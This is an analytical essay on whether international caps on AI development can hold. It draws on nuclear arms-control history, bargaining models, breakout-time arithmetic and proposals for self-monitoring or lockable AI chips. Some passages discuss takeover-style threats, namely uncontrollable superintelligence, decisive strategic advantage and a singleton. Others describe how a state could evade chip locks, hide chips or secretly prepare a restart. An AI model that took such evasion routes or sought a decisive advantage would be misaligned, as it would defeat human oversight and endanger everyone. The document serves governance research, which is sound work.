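In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. A small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, because each side fears what the other fears. Suppose each of two governments has a 5 percent chance of breaking a cap for reasons of its own, and fear of coming second adds half the probability it assigns to a breach by the other. Each must also allow for the other's fear, so each government's total probability of a breach, q, settles where q = 5% + 0.5q, which is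 10 percent. If fear adds four fifths instead of half, q is 25 percent. These figures are illustrative, but a shorter breakout time would raise q, because coming second is worse when there is less time to respond.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling also considered whether too great a capacity for surprise could backfire. An enemy that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may decide to strike first.

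Two states can end up at war even if they know everything about each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a state whose rival is about to become much stronger. The rival would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. In a simple version of his model, where both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, it fights if

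Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If war destroys 20 percent, the declining state fights when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If an attack destroys only 5 percent, a rise of a little over 5 points is enough.

Powell finds the same mechanism where attacking first brings an advantage, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to attack first. This is a serious problem for a cap because inspections, however good, can show what a rival is doing today but can't bind it to do the same next year.

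People who expected an intelligence explosion made an early version of this argument about AI. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, reported their claim that regulation would fail because countries compete, just as they thought nuclear counter-proliferation had failed. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) added that governments can punish a nuclear violation afterwards, whereas a secret intelligence explosion might leave the violator strong enough to withstand any sanctions. They thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons but would find it harder to coordinate, and they did not conclude that agreements are hopeless.

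The last step draws most on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let its holder dominate the world, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. Any of these writers may reject some of the six steps.

### How much a lead is worth

Shulman and Armstrong argue that a short lead could matter more in AI than in other technologies. An intelligence explosion would speed up all other research, so a rival a few months behind could be many generations behind in weapons. If military research went 20 times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress. They think a gap that large is much more likely than a one-generation advantage to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

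Leads of that length are fairly common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, although the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let anyone disarm a nuclear power. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. (Artificial general intelligence means AI about as good as people at most mental work.) He argues that a disarming strike would be extremely complex and that the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and add other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage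 could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

This argument seems convincing for a lead that is months old, when the leader has designs for new weapons but few factories to make them. It is less convincing for a lead that lasts, since the leader could keep working on ways around each of the defender's tricks. It also doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or subvert whole societies.

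Leaders may not believe him, either. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible. For the same reason, the risk that a state will lose control of the AI that gives it the lead is only a partial deterrent, because a government that trusts its own engineers will discount it.

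### Keeping breakout time long

Governments can keep breakout time from approaching zero by setting the cap further below the danger threshold, or by dismantling chips and chip factories, which might take a decade or more to rebuild.

But both measures get harder to sustain. Better methods would probably make a fixed cap on training ineffective within two to eight years, on the earlier estimates, and repeated cuts to the cap would eventually restrict ordinary computers. Political pressure would mostly favor raising the cap. Shulman and Armstrong point out that each small advance in AI brings large economic and humanitarian benefits, while the danger looks distant and uncertain.

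Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI with the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments banned under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company exaggerates the difference, but a cap on AI would still face far richer opponents.

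Deep cuts can also make a first move more tempting, as Schelling noticed about missiles. Suppose a country needs more than 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile destroys its target half the time. If both sides have 200, an attacker can fire one missile at each of the defender's and leave only 100. If both have 400, the attacker would need to fire two at each, or 800 in all, to leave only 100. It doesn't have that many, so the higher limit is more stable.

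A hidden stock of chips also gives a larger advantage when the cap is lower. If two countries each have 10 million chips and one secretly keeps another 100,000, it has 1 percent more than its rival. If each has only 100,000, the same hidden stock doubles its computing power. The cut still delays superintelligence, because the cheating country has fewer chips in total. So a government that fears superintelligence should welcome deep cuts, but one that mainly fears its rival may find them unsettling unless inspectors are very good at finding hidden chips.

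### Locks instead of responses

Governments probably couldn't respond to anything in an afternoon. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, say that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Instant detection would also be hard to achieve. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical. Inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets to tell them apart, and governments will want to restrict that access.

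A physical lock avoids some of this delay because it obstructs a violation before anyone has noticed it, made an accusation or held a vote. One that Scher describes limits how fast groups of chips can communicate. In a typical large training run, groups of perhaps 64 chips each process part of the data and exchange results after every step. When the same chips run a finished model, the groups hardly need to communicate. Slow connections between groups would therefore make large training runs very inefficient but barely affect ordinary use.

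The owner can still remove the lock, but that takes time. In the earlier example, a state that expelled the inspectors needed 23 days to train a dangerous model on 5 million H100-equivalents. If it first had to spend 30 days rebuilding the connections, the others would have 53 days to respond. Better algorithms could shorten the training to almost nothing, but not the rebuilding, because technicians would still have to lay the cables. A lock can therefore set a minimum breakout time for monitored chips, and if that minimum is longer than the response takes, the argument fails for those chips.

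However, locks do nothing about hidden chips, and they may be weaker than they look. Scher is wary of locks built into the chips because a state that owns the chips has the means and opportunity to tamper with the locks. He also asks whether slow connections would still prevent large training runs if developers got better at training across scattered sites.

AI could also help inspectors. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that early AI systems might make verification manageable. A system that continuously reads satellite images, customs records and power bills could shorten the detection delay considerably. It would shorten the implementation delay less, as long as people insist on deciding for themselves whether to attack a nuclear power.

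### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

Governments have not always cheated or attacked when they could not respond to a rival's breakout in time. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. Iran apparently never tried to break out, but its adversaries attacked it anyway, so a short breakout time can provoke a strike even when nobody breaks out.

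Powell's formula suggests why such attacks are rare between great powers. If a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile. But the formula assumes that a later war would be just as destructive as one today. Suppose instead that war today would destroy half the value, but superintelligence would later let the rival win without any damage. A state with an even chance of winning now would keep a quarter of the value on average by fighting, and nothing by waiting. Whether nuclear weapons would still deter a state with AGI, as Fearon claims, therefore affects both the value of a lead and the temptation to attack before a rival gets one.

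Powell also discusses Fearon's encouraging result that two states can bargain peacefully over territory that makes its owner stronger, as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when one step shifts it a lot. By analogy, two countries that raise an AI cap together in small steps might do so peacefully, but a secret training run that crosses the danger threshold in a week would be a very large step.

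Scher raises a different objection, that superintelligence is "self-destructive" in a way that nuclear weapons are not. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government that believes this has nothing to gain from a breakout and less to fear from a rival that believes the same.

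A moderate level of worry would not be enough. Say a government values life under the cap at 1 and victory at V, and thinks there is a probability q that its own rushed AI would destroy it. Breaking out is worth it if

(1 − q) × V > 1

If victory is worth twice as much as life under the cap, the government cheats whenever it thinks q is below 50 percent. If victory is worth five times as much, it cheats whenever it thinks q is below 80 percent.

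Fear of the technology also protects the cap only while each government expects the other to hold back. Once a government is convinced that its rival will build superintelligence anyway, it faces the danger of extinction whatever it does. It may then prefer to build the system first, especially if it considers its own engineers more careful. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reflects this. Its preamble expresses alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone, yet it still makes the treaty's stability depend on verification.

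The cap's safety also depends on the member that fears AI least. Shulman and Armstrong expect the powers that are most optimistic or cavalier about the risks to be the most likely to take the lead. NIPP, an American defense think tank, expects China to use any slowdown to catch up, and compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under Cold War agreements. Being behind does give China a motive to cheat, but that motive would be weaker if its leaders came to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves.

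Even a government that fears superintelligence might cheat a little. Scher compares current AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and a general who wants a somewhat better military AI can easily persuade himself that the cliff is still far away. The danger to the cheater itself therefore deters an all-out dash for superintelligence much more than it deters a small, secret step over the cap.

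Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. If she is right, a cap just below the threshold could keep everyone in the most dangerous period for years. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. Good inspections would address much of Kreps's concern without speeding up the race, though states would still be unsure what their rivals intend.

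### Failing eventually and failing too soon

Almost any agreement fails if one waits long enough. The table assumes that a cap has the same chance of collapsing every year:

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent | 37 percent |
| 2 percent | 82 percent | 55 percent | 13 percent |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 21 percent | Under 1 percent |
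| 10 percent | 35 percent | 4 percent | Almost none |

Step 5 is therefore close to a truism, and it has little bearing on whether a cap is worth having. A cap meant to gain time for safety research only has to last until that research succeeds. Plan A allows eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, and at a 5 percent yearly risk of failure it would have a 57 percent chance of lasting that long. A thirty-year halt would probably fail at the same risk. The real risk might also rise each year, as it would if the response window shrank as Gan describes, so a quiet first few years would be weak evidence that the cap would last.

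The nuclear record offers some support for temporary limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was in force for fifteen years. It expired in February 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes. The IAEA's older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear plants, but according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), every weapons program behind those plants ended or came to light before it produced a bomb. The programs were slow enough for others to make up for the failed inspections. An AI breakout that takes weeks would leave little time for that.

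An AI cap would also need independent inspection, which has become less common in arms control agreements over the past thirty years (Uppsala University, 2026). The same study found that nearly 40 percent of these agreements have no oversight at all.

How long a cap has to last depends on what its members fear. If they fear losing control of AI, the cap only has to last until every party has a reliable way to keep control, after which its collapse would be much less dangerous. If they fear domination by a rival, safer AI doesn't help, because they are afraid of a superintelligence that obeys a rival. They would need a defense against it or an arrangement that never ends. The claim that every cap eventually fails is therefore a much stronger objection for members who fear domination, which is presumably why some of them favor a single developer.

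### From unstable caps to a single developer

There are good reasons to want fewer developers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that skimp on safety to finish first, and find that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that a power with a decisive lead could enforce safety rules on everyone and then "go slow". *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* also presents some form of global government as the long-run answer to states that defect. Powell adds a less attractive motive, which is that a state may decide to eliminate a threat if deterring it forever would cost more. Inspections that grow more expensive every year could encourage that decision.

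The weakness of caps doesn't mean a monopoly would do better. A monopolist would also have to find and stop every outside project before it crossed the danger threshold, so its response time would have to be shorter than the breakout time. It could decide faster than a council of states, and it would have no rival of equal power. But if a small group could build superintelligence in a month on a few hidden chips, it would threaten a monopolist as much as the members of a treaty. If the monopolist could prevent this by controlling the supply of chips, a coalition might be able to do the same. Scher guesses that only about three factories make the essential part of nearly all AI chips.

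The monopolist could escape this problem by building a superintelligence to guard against all others, but it would have to cross the danger threshold itself to do so. A monopoly is valuable because it removes the pressure to hurry, but it does not make the first superintelligence safe.

Someone also has to create the monopoly. If governments do it by agreement, each gives up its own program in return for a promised share in a joint one. Once the joint project has a decisive lead, whoever runs it can break the promise. This is Powell's commitment problem. Suppose two equal powers merge their programs, and running the joint project would raise one power's chance of winning a war from even to certain. By Powell's formula, the other power would rather fight than accept this shift unless war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake. The founders could divide control so that nothing runs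 without the consent of both, but they would then depend on a multilateral agreement again, and one of them could also copy the model weights and leave. Shulman and Armstrong warn that the worst outcome, a totalitarian state, might be permanent.

If one state instead tries to win the monopoly, its rivals have strong reason to stop it, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue. Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The argument against caps rests on the same kind of fear, so anyone who accepts steps 1 and 4 should expect an attempt at monopoly to provoke an attack. Mueller lists three ways to avert one: protecting and hiding the project, threatening retaliation, or reassuring rivals with openness and shared technology. The first conflicts with the third, because a hidden project can't reassure rivals,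 and it is hard to retaliate for sabotage when nobody can prove who did it.

Some arrangements fall between a loose treaty and a single developer. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards and keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to accept enforcement, since members could win government contracts and outsiders could lose access to markets, but the cartel would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Bostrom's idea of a singleton includes not only a victorious state or company but also a set of global norms with effective means of enforcing them, so an AI treaty strong enough to enforce itself would qualify. Lasting safety could therefore require a single authority without requiring a single developer. Some people draw the opposite lesson from short breakout times,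 arguing that rivals who can all restart quickly have little to gain by going first.

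## The argument that mutual latency can hold a cap in place

Mutual latency is a condition in which every party to a cap could restart AI development quickly and none expects to gain by going first. A state that breaks a cap wants to get ahead of its rivals, so it cares less about how fast it can restart than about how much of a head start it would have. If every party could restart within days, a state that cheated would be ahead only until the others noticed and followed. It would have broken the treaty for a small lead in a race it could have started openly.

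The size of the head start depends on three times. Suppose the violator needs R_V months to get forbidden research running, the other side needs R_O, and the detection delay is D. The violator is ready after R_V months and the other side after D + R_O, so

head start = D + R_O − R_V

If both sides need the same time to restart, the side that restarts first gets a head start equal to the detection delay, whether a restart takes a day or a year. The Americans who proposed the earliest version of this arrangement, for nuclear weapons, wanted restarts to be slow as well as equally long.

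### Dangerous plants in every country

A committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to run everything that could contribute to a bomb, including uranium mines, enrichment plants, plutonium reactors and research on explosives. Nations and companies would keep safer work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. The committee did not believe that inspectors could adequately police national programs. It argued that spotting an activity that is banned outright is much easier than telling whether a permitted one serves a forbidden purpose.

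Each of the Authority's plants had to be in some country, and that country could seize it. United Nations guards would be little more than a token force. The committee proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could take over similar ones on theirs. In 1946 all the American plants were in the United States, and other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programs of their own.

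The committee also wanted to make it slow to turn seized material or plants into weapons. The Authority would keep stocks small, choose plant designs that were hard to misuse, and where possible mix the material with substances that made it unusable in bombs. The committee estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. Everybody would notice the seizure at once, so the detection delay would be close to zero. The violator would therefore gain almost no head start, and other countries would have a year to prepare.

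This balance would have taken years to build. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that their country would be in a favorable position if the plan broke down before then, because the existing plants would still be in the United States. That is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet Union, which vetoed a version of the plan at the United Nations. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty if one side started with far more chips.

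### Deterrence without weapons

Strategists largely forgot the balance of plants once both superpowers had arsenals, but some still saw value in being able to build weapons quickly. Ford traces this idea through the Cold War in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010). The strategist Herman Kahn argued that a country able to rearm fast could sign arms-control agreements more safely, because a cheat would expect that country to catch up.

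Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, based a plan to abolish nuclear weapons on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Governments would destroy their bombs but keep the means of making them in an agreed state of readiness. Anyone who rearmed would soon face rearmed rivals, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Schell thought abolition was possible because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, a fact usually raised as an objection to it. He expected this knowledge to keep deterrence working without a world government.

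Later versions of the idea allowed faster rearmament. In 1993 Roger Molander and Peter Wilson of RAND suggested that the major powers keep a few weapons and be able to rebuild hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. In 1997 Michael Mazarr described "virtual nuclear arsenals" of partly dismantled weapons, with warheads stored apart from missiles. A state could reassemble a few dozen of these weapons in days or weeks. The United States has since used a milder form of the idea. It has invested in the ability to make new warheads and used this to justify keeping fewer spares, though it still has a large arsenal ready for use.

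The political scientist Kenneth Waltz rejected Schell's formula. In his view, only finished weapons deter, and countries relying on factories would worry constantly that others could produce weapons faster. An AI cap could cause the same worry. Without breaking the limit, each side might rehearse its restart, store code ready to run and keep its chips wired for training. Breakout times would then shrink on both sides without making either feel safer.

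### The race to rearm

If disarmed states can all rebuild their weapons, a crisis could start a race that one of them wins. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, imagined a dozen or so disarmed powers with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and preselected targets among one another's nuclear facilities. The first to build a few bombs could use them to destroy its enemy's factories, or threaten to use them unless the enemy let in inspectors or surrendered. Every state would have to assume that the others had hidden some material, since enough plutonium for a bomb fits in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. Ford compares such fears to those of 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to act before Russia finished mobilizing.

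Schelling accepted that latency might deter rearmament, since former nuclear powers could warn that they would promptly match it. But he pointed out that a state might match its rival by rushing to build a weapon to use against the rival's facilities, which is much less reassuring than a return to the old balance.

Mazarr replied that states were highly unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford doubts this, because a state with a brief monopoly would have a strong reason to strike before it ended, whatever its official doctrine. Bruce Blair, who favored taking nuclear forces off alert, thought that the first weapons rebuilt would stabilize the rest of the crisis. Ford points out that this sounds like an argument for never dismantling the weapons.

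The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation offers a better answer. It argues that powers that had agreed to disarm would already have concluded that a few nuclear weapons are not much use for defeating armies, and would have arranged a swift conventional response to violations. They would therefore have less reason to rearm in a crisis or to panic if a rival did. This seems right for most crises. But Schelling was mainly worried about a major war, in which a government facing defeat might change its mind about the weapons and the other powers might no longer be able to agree on a response.

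His objection applies only partly to AI. A country's first bombs immediately give it a way to stop its rival from building any, whereas a slightly better AI model usually gives its owner no such power, so the rival can keep training. The objection would apply fully if a small lead let one side disable the other's data centers by cyberattack, or if the lead kept growing until such an attack became possible.

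### What latent states have experienced

Nuclear latency has sometimes brought benefits. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, and Japan's foreign minister said his country was not considering nuclear weapons. Ford cites this as an example of a state gaining security from its ability to build nuclear weapons. But Japan gained that security from an ally that wanted to prevent proliferation rather than from deterring an enemy.

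Latency has also provoked attacks. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and Iran's short breakout time did not protect it from attack in 2025. These cases are poor tests of mutual latency, because the attackers already had nuclear weapons and their targets could not have matched them by restarting a weapons program.

India and Pakistan came closer to mutual latency. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time. India tested openly in May 1998, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. India's head start gave it no lasting monopoly, as the theory predicts. But the likelihood that Pakistan would respond quickly did not stop India, which was also concerned about China and its own prestige. A state may break an AI cap for similar reasons, even if it expects no lead over the rival that the cap was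 meant to balance.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie apply the argument to agreements built on their self-monitoring AI chips. In one kind of agreement, the chips would only report, so each government could show that it was complying but could quit at any time. In another kind, the chips would block forbidden work, and new rules would need the signatures of all the leading members or a large majority.

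Chips that refuse to run prohibited work could give a violator a long head start. If one government secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, its rivals' chips would still be locked, and the rivals might take months to unlock them. In the formula for the head start, R_V would be close to zero and R_O would be large. If the chips only reported violations, the rivals could leave the agreement on the day they discovered the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the looser agreement would probably be more stable, provided that it reduces the danger as much as the stricter one.

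They test this with a simple model of two powers. Life under the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning the race is worth V, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If q is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first to defect wins a race that doesn't, then cheating does not pay as long as

(1 − q) × w × V < 1

With no head start, w is about 50 percent between equals, and a longer head start raises it. The table shows how high w can go before cheating pays:

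| Value of winning (V) | 10 percent risk of catastrophe | 20 percent | 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74 percent | 83 percent | Any |
| 2 | 56 percent | 63 percent | 83 percent |
| 3 | 37 percent | 42 percent | 56 percent |

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that the value of winning, V, is at most 1.5 and that the risk is at least 10 percent. A cheat would then need about a three-in-four chance of winning, and they expect inspections to be fast enough to make such odds very unlikely. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to V. If V is 3 and the risk is 10 or 20 percent, the required chance of winning is below 50 percent, so a government would rather run an even race than keep the agreement. Mutual latency can't help in that case, because it only removes the advantage of going first, and the government would want to race even without that advantage.

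They state that no head start can make cheating worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/V, but the correct threshold from their inequality is 1 − 1/V. The correction helps their case if V is 1.5, because the threshold falls from 67 percent to 33 percent, but hurts it if V is 5, because the threshold rises from 20 percent to 80 percent.

Agreements also look more stable in the model because it gives defeat the same value as extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI. If a defeated state kept 30 percent of the value it had under the agreement, the limit in their main case would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

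A country that is ahead also has less reason to sign. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and V is 1.5, it prefers the agreement only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make up the difference.

They describe one case in which chips that refuse forbidden work would be better. If a few hours of that work could bring a decisive lead, nobody could respond in time, and an agreement that anyone can leave at will would be dangerous. They did not find this case particularly plausible in April 2025, but it becomes more plausible the closer a cap is to the danger threshold.

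### Chips within a rival's reach

Plan A's "mutually assured compute destruction" is also meant to ensure that neither side gains by leaving first, because both would lose most of their chips if the deal collapsed.

Ideally, neither side would have to fire a missile. The United States could not defend its data centers in Mongolia, so it would destroy the chips there as it withdrew, to keep China from taking them. China would do the same at its data centers in Canada. If the sites were farther from the rival, their owner might try to defend them, or the rival might decide that destroying them was not worth it. Either way, large numbers of chips could survive into an open race.

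Both countries would then fall back on smaller stocks kept in "cold storage", in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal. These stocks could include chips that can run only a safer model, whose weights are built into the hardware. Both sides could still restart, but from a lower level, which would lengthen breakout time for each. A contributor to Plan A estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years, so the scheme could well be needed.

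The arrangement would work only if both sides destroyed their chips at about the same time. A government that delayed for a week while its rival complied could gain a far larger advantage than most secret projects would bring. Like any deep cut, destruction would also make hidden chips matter more. A hidden 500,000 chips would add less than half a percent to a stock of 105 million, but 10 percent to the 5 million left in storage. The stored chips would also have to be safe from attack, even though the exposed ones are meant to be vulnerable.

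### Shared power to switch chips off

Governments could also hold the power to stop one another's chips without destroying them. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that run only with an operating license, which each bloc of states could withhold from the others. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run or much larger uses of existing models. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such vetoes often. The vetoes are meant to give a country that is falling behind some leverage, so that it can ask the leader to slow down or share its technology without threatening an attack.

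An off switch for chips can undermine mutual latency if only one side can use it. That government could start a race with a large advantage by turning off its rival's chips and leaving its own running. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed the controlling processor for another bloc's chips might exploit flaws it had deliberately put in the licensing mechanism. They suggest putting two processors in every chip, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree. The extra hardware would raise the mechanism's cost, perhaps from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

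Aarne and Petrie outline a scheme in which every major power must sign any change to the rules on the chips, and each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. A majority is enough to extend the existing rules, so one member can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

In a more centralized version, an international body would run most of the world's frontier chips at a few secure sites, and each member state could halt dangerous work there on its own. A violation could then go ahead only if every member failed to act. But adding members also makes unjustified halts more likely. If each member has a 2 percent chance per year of stopping the chips by mistake or in bad faith, the yearly chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with five members and 18 percent with ten. That risk may be acceptable for a research site, but not for chips that run hospitals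 and banks.

### What a one-month head start is worth

Suppose two equal powers have stopped at the same level of capability. One restarts in secret, and the other notices and restarts a month later. Let one unit of progress be what either power was achieving per month when it stopped, and assume that a lead of six units is decisive.

If research continues at a steady speed, the first power gains one unit before the second begins. After that, both gain one unit a month, so the lead stays at one unit however long they race.

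If better AI speeds up research, each month of progress is larger than the last. The second power follows exactly the same path one month later, but falls further behind in capability. If research speed grows exponentially at a monthly rate g, the lead after t months is

lead = e^(gt) × (1 − e^(−gh)) / g

where h is the head start in months, and t counts from the first restart and is at least h. With a head start of one month, this gives:

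| Research speed | Lead after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Lead becomes decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 unit | Never |
| Doubles every 6 months | 1.3 units | 1.9 units | 3.8 units | After 16 months |
| Doubles every 3 months | 1.8 units | 3.6 units | 14.3 units | After 8.2 months |

A month's head start is harmless in the first row but wins the race in the other two, even though neither country has more chips or better engineers. If speed doubled every month, the lead would become decisive after about three months.

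When capabilities grow steadily, a short head start is safe only if no single achievement lets the leader stop its rival. Suppose both powers are six units below a system that could disable a rival's data centers within two weeks. The first power builds it in month 6. The second would build it in month 7, but its data centers could already be disabled by then. Whether a short head start matters therefore depends on which capabilities are just above the cap as well as on how fast research accelerates.

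### What mutual latency requires

The example assumed that both powers do research equally fast once they restart. If the second to restart works at 80 percent of the first's speed, a one-month head start grows to a decisive lead of six units after 26 months, even with steady growth. At half the speed, it takes 11 months. Mutual latency therefore depends on rivals having similar chips, methods and staff, which may be hard to arrange between the United States and China. Gan also found that near-equals have shorter response windows, which is a drawback of equality.

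The means to restart must also survive a first attack. Suppose the violator begins by destroying half of its rival's chips, and research speed depends on the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes. The rival then works at 71 percent of its former speed, and the violator's lead becomes decisive after 18 months of otherwise steady growth. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the chips, the lead becomes decisive after a little over eight months.

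Schelling noticed that measures that slow a weapon down can easily make it more vulnerable. If a warhead is stored far from its missile, an enemy can disable the weapon by destroying the warhead, the missile or the means of bringing them together. Similarly, an AI program that must bring together chips from one store, weights from another and staff from civilian jobs gives an attacker several places to strike. The program's owner would need duplicates of whatever they couldn't quickly replace.

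The second power has to notice a breakout quickly, though noticing faster helps less when research accelerates. If research speed doubles every three months and the second power takes three months to notice and restart, the first power's lead becomes decisive after only 4.4 months, six weeks after the second power begins. With a one-month head start, the lead takes 8.2 months to become decisive, and with a one-week head start it takes almost 14.

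Finally, the lead must not grow by itself before somebody can stop the race, so a low cap is more compatible with mutual latency than a high one. If the cap is far below the level at which AI can do most AI research, growth is likely to be steadier, and the two powers would have longer to agree on another halt. An equal ability to restart may encourage each power to restart first if the cap is just below that level.

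Even when all of this holds, the violator must believe that its rival would restart. Gan found that the threat to restart is not credible if the rival considers a race too dangerous.

### Fast restarts and short breakout times

If equal restart times cancel out, it may seem pointless to make them short. The trouble is that the violator may have prepared in secret. In the worst case it has already done all the work of restarting when the others begin to look, so that R_V is zero and

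head start = D + R_O

With a detection delay of one month, a violator's head start is 13 months if the others need a year to restart, but about five weeks if they need a week. The best argument for fast restarts is that they limit how much anyone can gain by preparing in secret.

But fast restarts also leave every party close to the danger threshold. Once an agreement based on them fails, the parties are soon racing with all their chips. Aarne and Petrie warn of this for chips that only report, and add that the greater danger might itself discourage governments from starting a race. That is somewhat reassuring for a government that fears its rival, but not very reassuring for one that thinks a single race could end in extinction.

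Suppose that fast restarts halve the yearly risk of collapse from 4 percent to 2, but let the parties reach the danger threshold one year after a collapse instead of five. The chance that someone reaches the threshold within ten years is then 17 percent with fast restarts and 18 percent with slow ones. Within twenty years, the chances are 32 and 46 percent. On these invented figures, the extra stability barely makes up for the shorter warning in a ten-year agreement, but clearly does in a twenty-year one. If fast restarts reduced the risk of collapse only slightly, slow ones would be safer over both periods.

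The 1946 plan suggests that governments could avoid much of this choice by making restarts depend on slow steps that nobody can complete in secret. A country that seized an international plant would have alerted everyone a year before it had an arsenal. For AI, the equivalent might be reconnecting thousands of chips in an inspected building, or moving them there from a guarded store. A violator could hardly do this work in advance, so the others could start their own restarts at almost the same time, while everyone was still months from the threshold. A software lock that one side can secretly defeat gives that side a head start, because it slows only the governments that comply.

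## Setting and adjusting a cap by its breakout time

A lower cap lengthens breakout time, as do slow, visible restarts. To decide how low to set the cap, negotiators can first decide how much warning they need, then choose a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would take at least that long to reach the danger threshold. Setting the cap at the most capable AI that is not yet dangerous might leave too little warning. A model that is harmless in itself may be good enough at AI research to help build a dangerous one within a few months, and inspectors might need longer than that to notice.

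### The breakout-time pause

The breakout-time pause, a proposal from September 2026, takes this method from the Iran deal. It sets the danger threshold at AI that can do all AI research by itself or help someone attack people with biological weapons. Under the proposal, the cap should leave a violator at least two to three years away from building such AI.

The target is deliberately longer than the parties need because any estimate of breakout time could be badly wrong. The true breakout time should be at least a year, so that slow institutions can react. Suppose again that a finding takes six months on average and a response takes two months. The parties would then catch a violation in time in 99.7 percent of cases if breakout takes three years, 81 percent if it takes one year, and 28 percent if it takes four months. So if the true breakout time is only a third of the estimate, the error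 is tolerable when the estimate was three years but not when it was one. Errors of this size are plausible. In the example of the 100,000 hidden chips, a different guess about training needs cut the time to automate AI research from three years to 11 months.

The proposal estimates that at current rates AI could fully automate AI research within one or two years. That estimate already puts the best existing models above the cap, so developers would have to delete the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. MIRI's draft is milder here, since it lets people keep using existing models and limits only further training.

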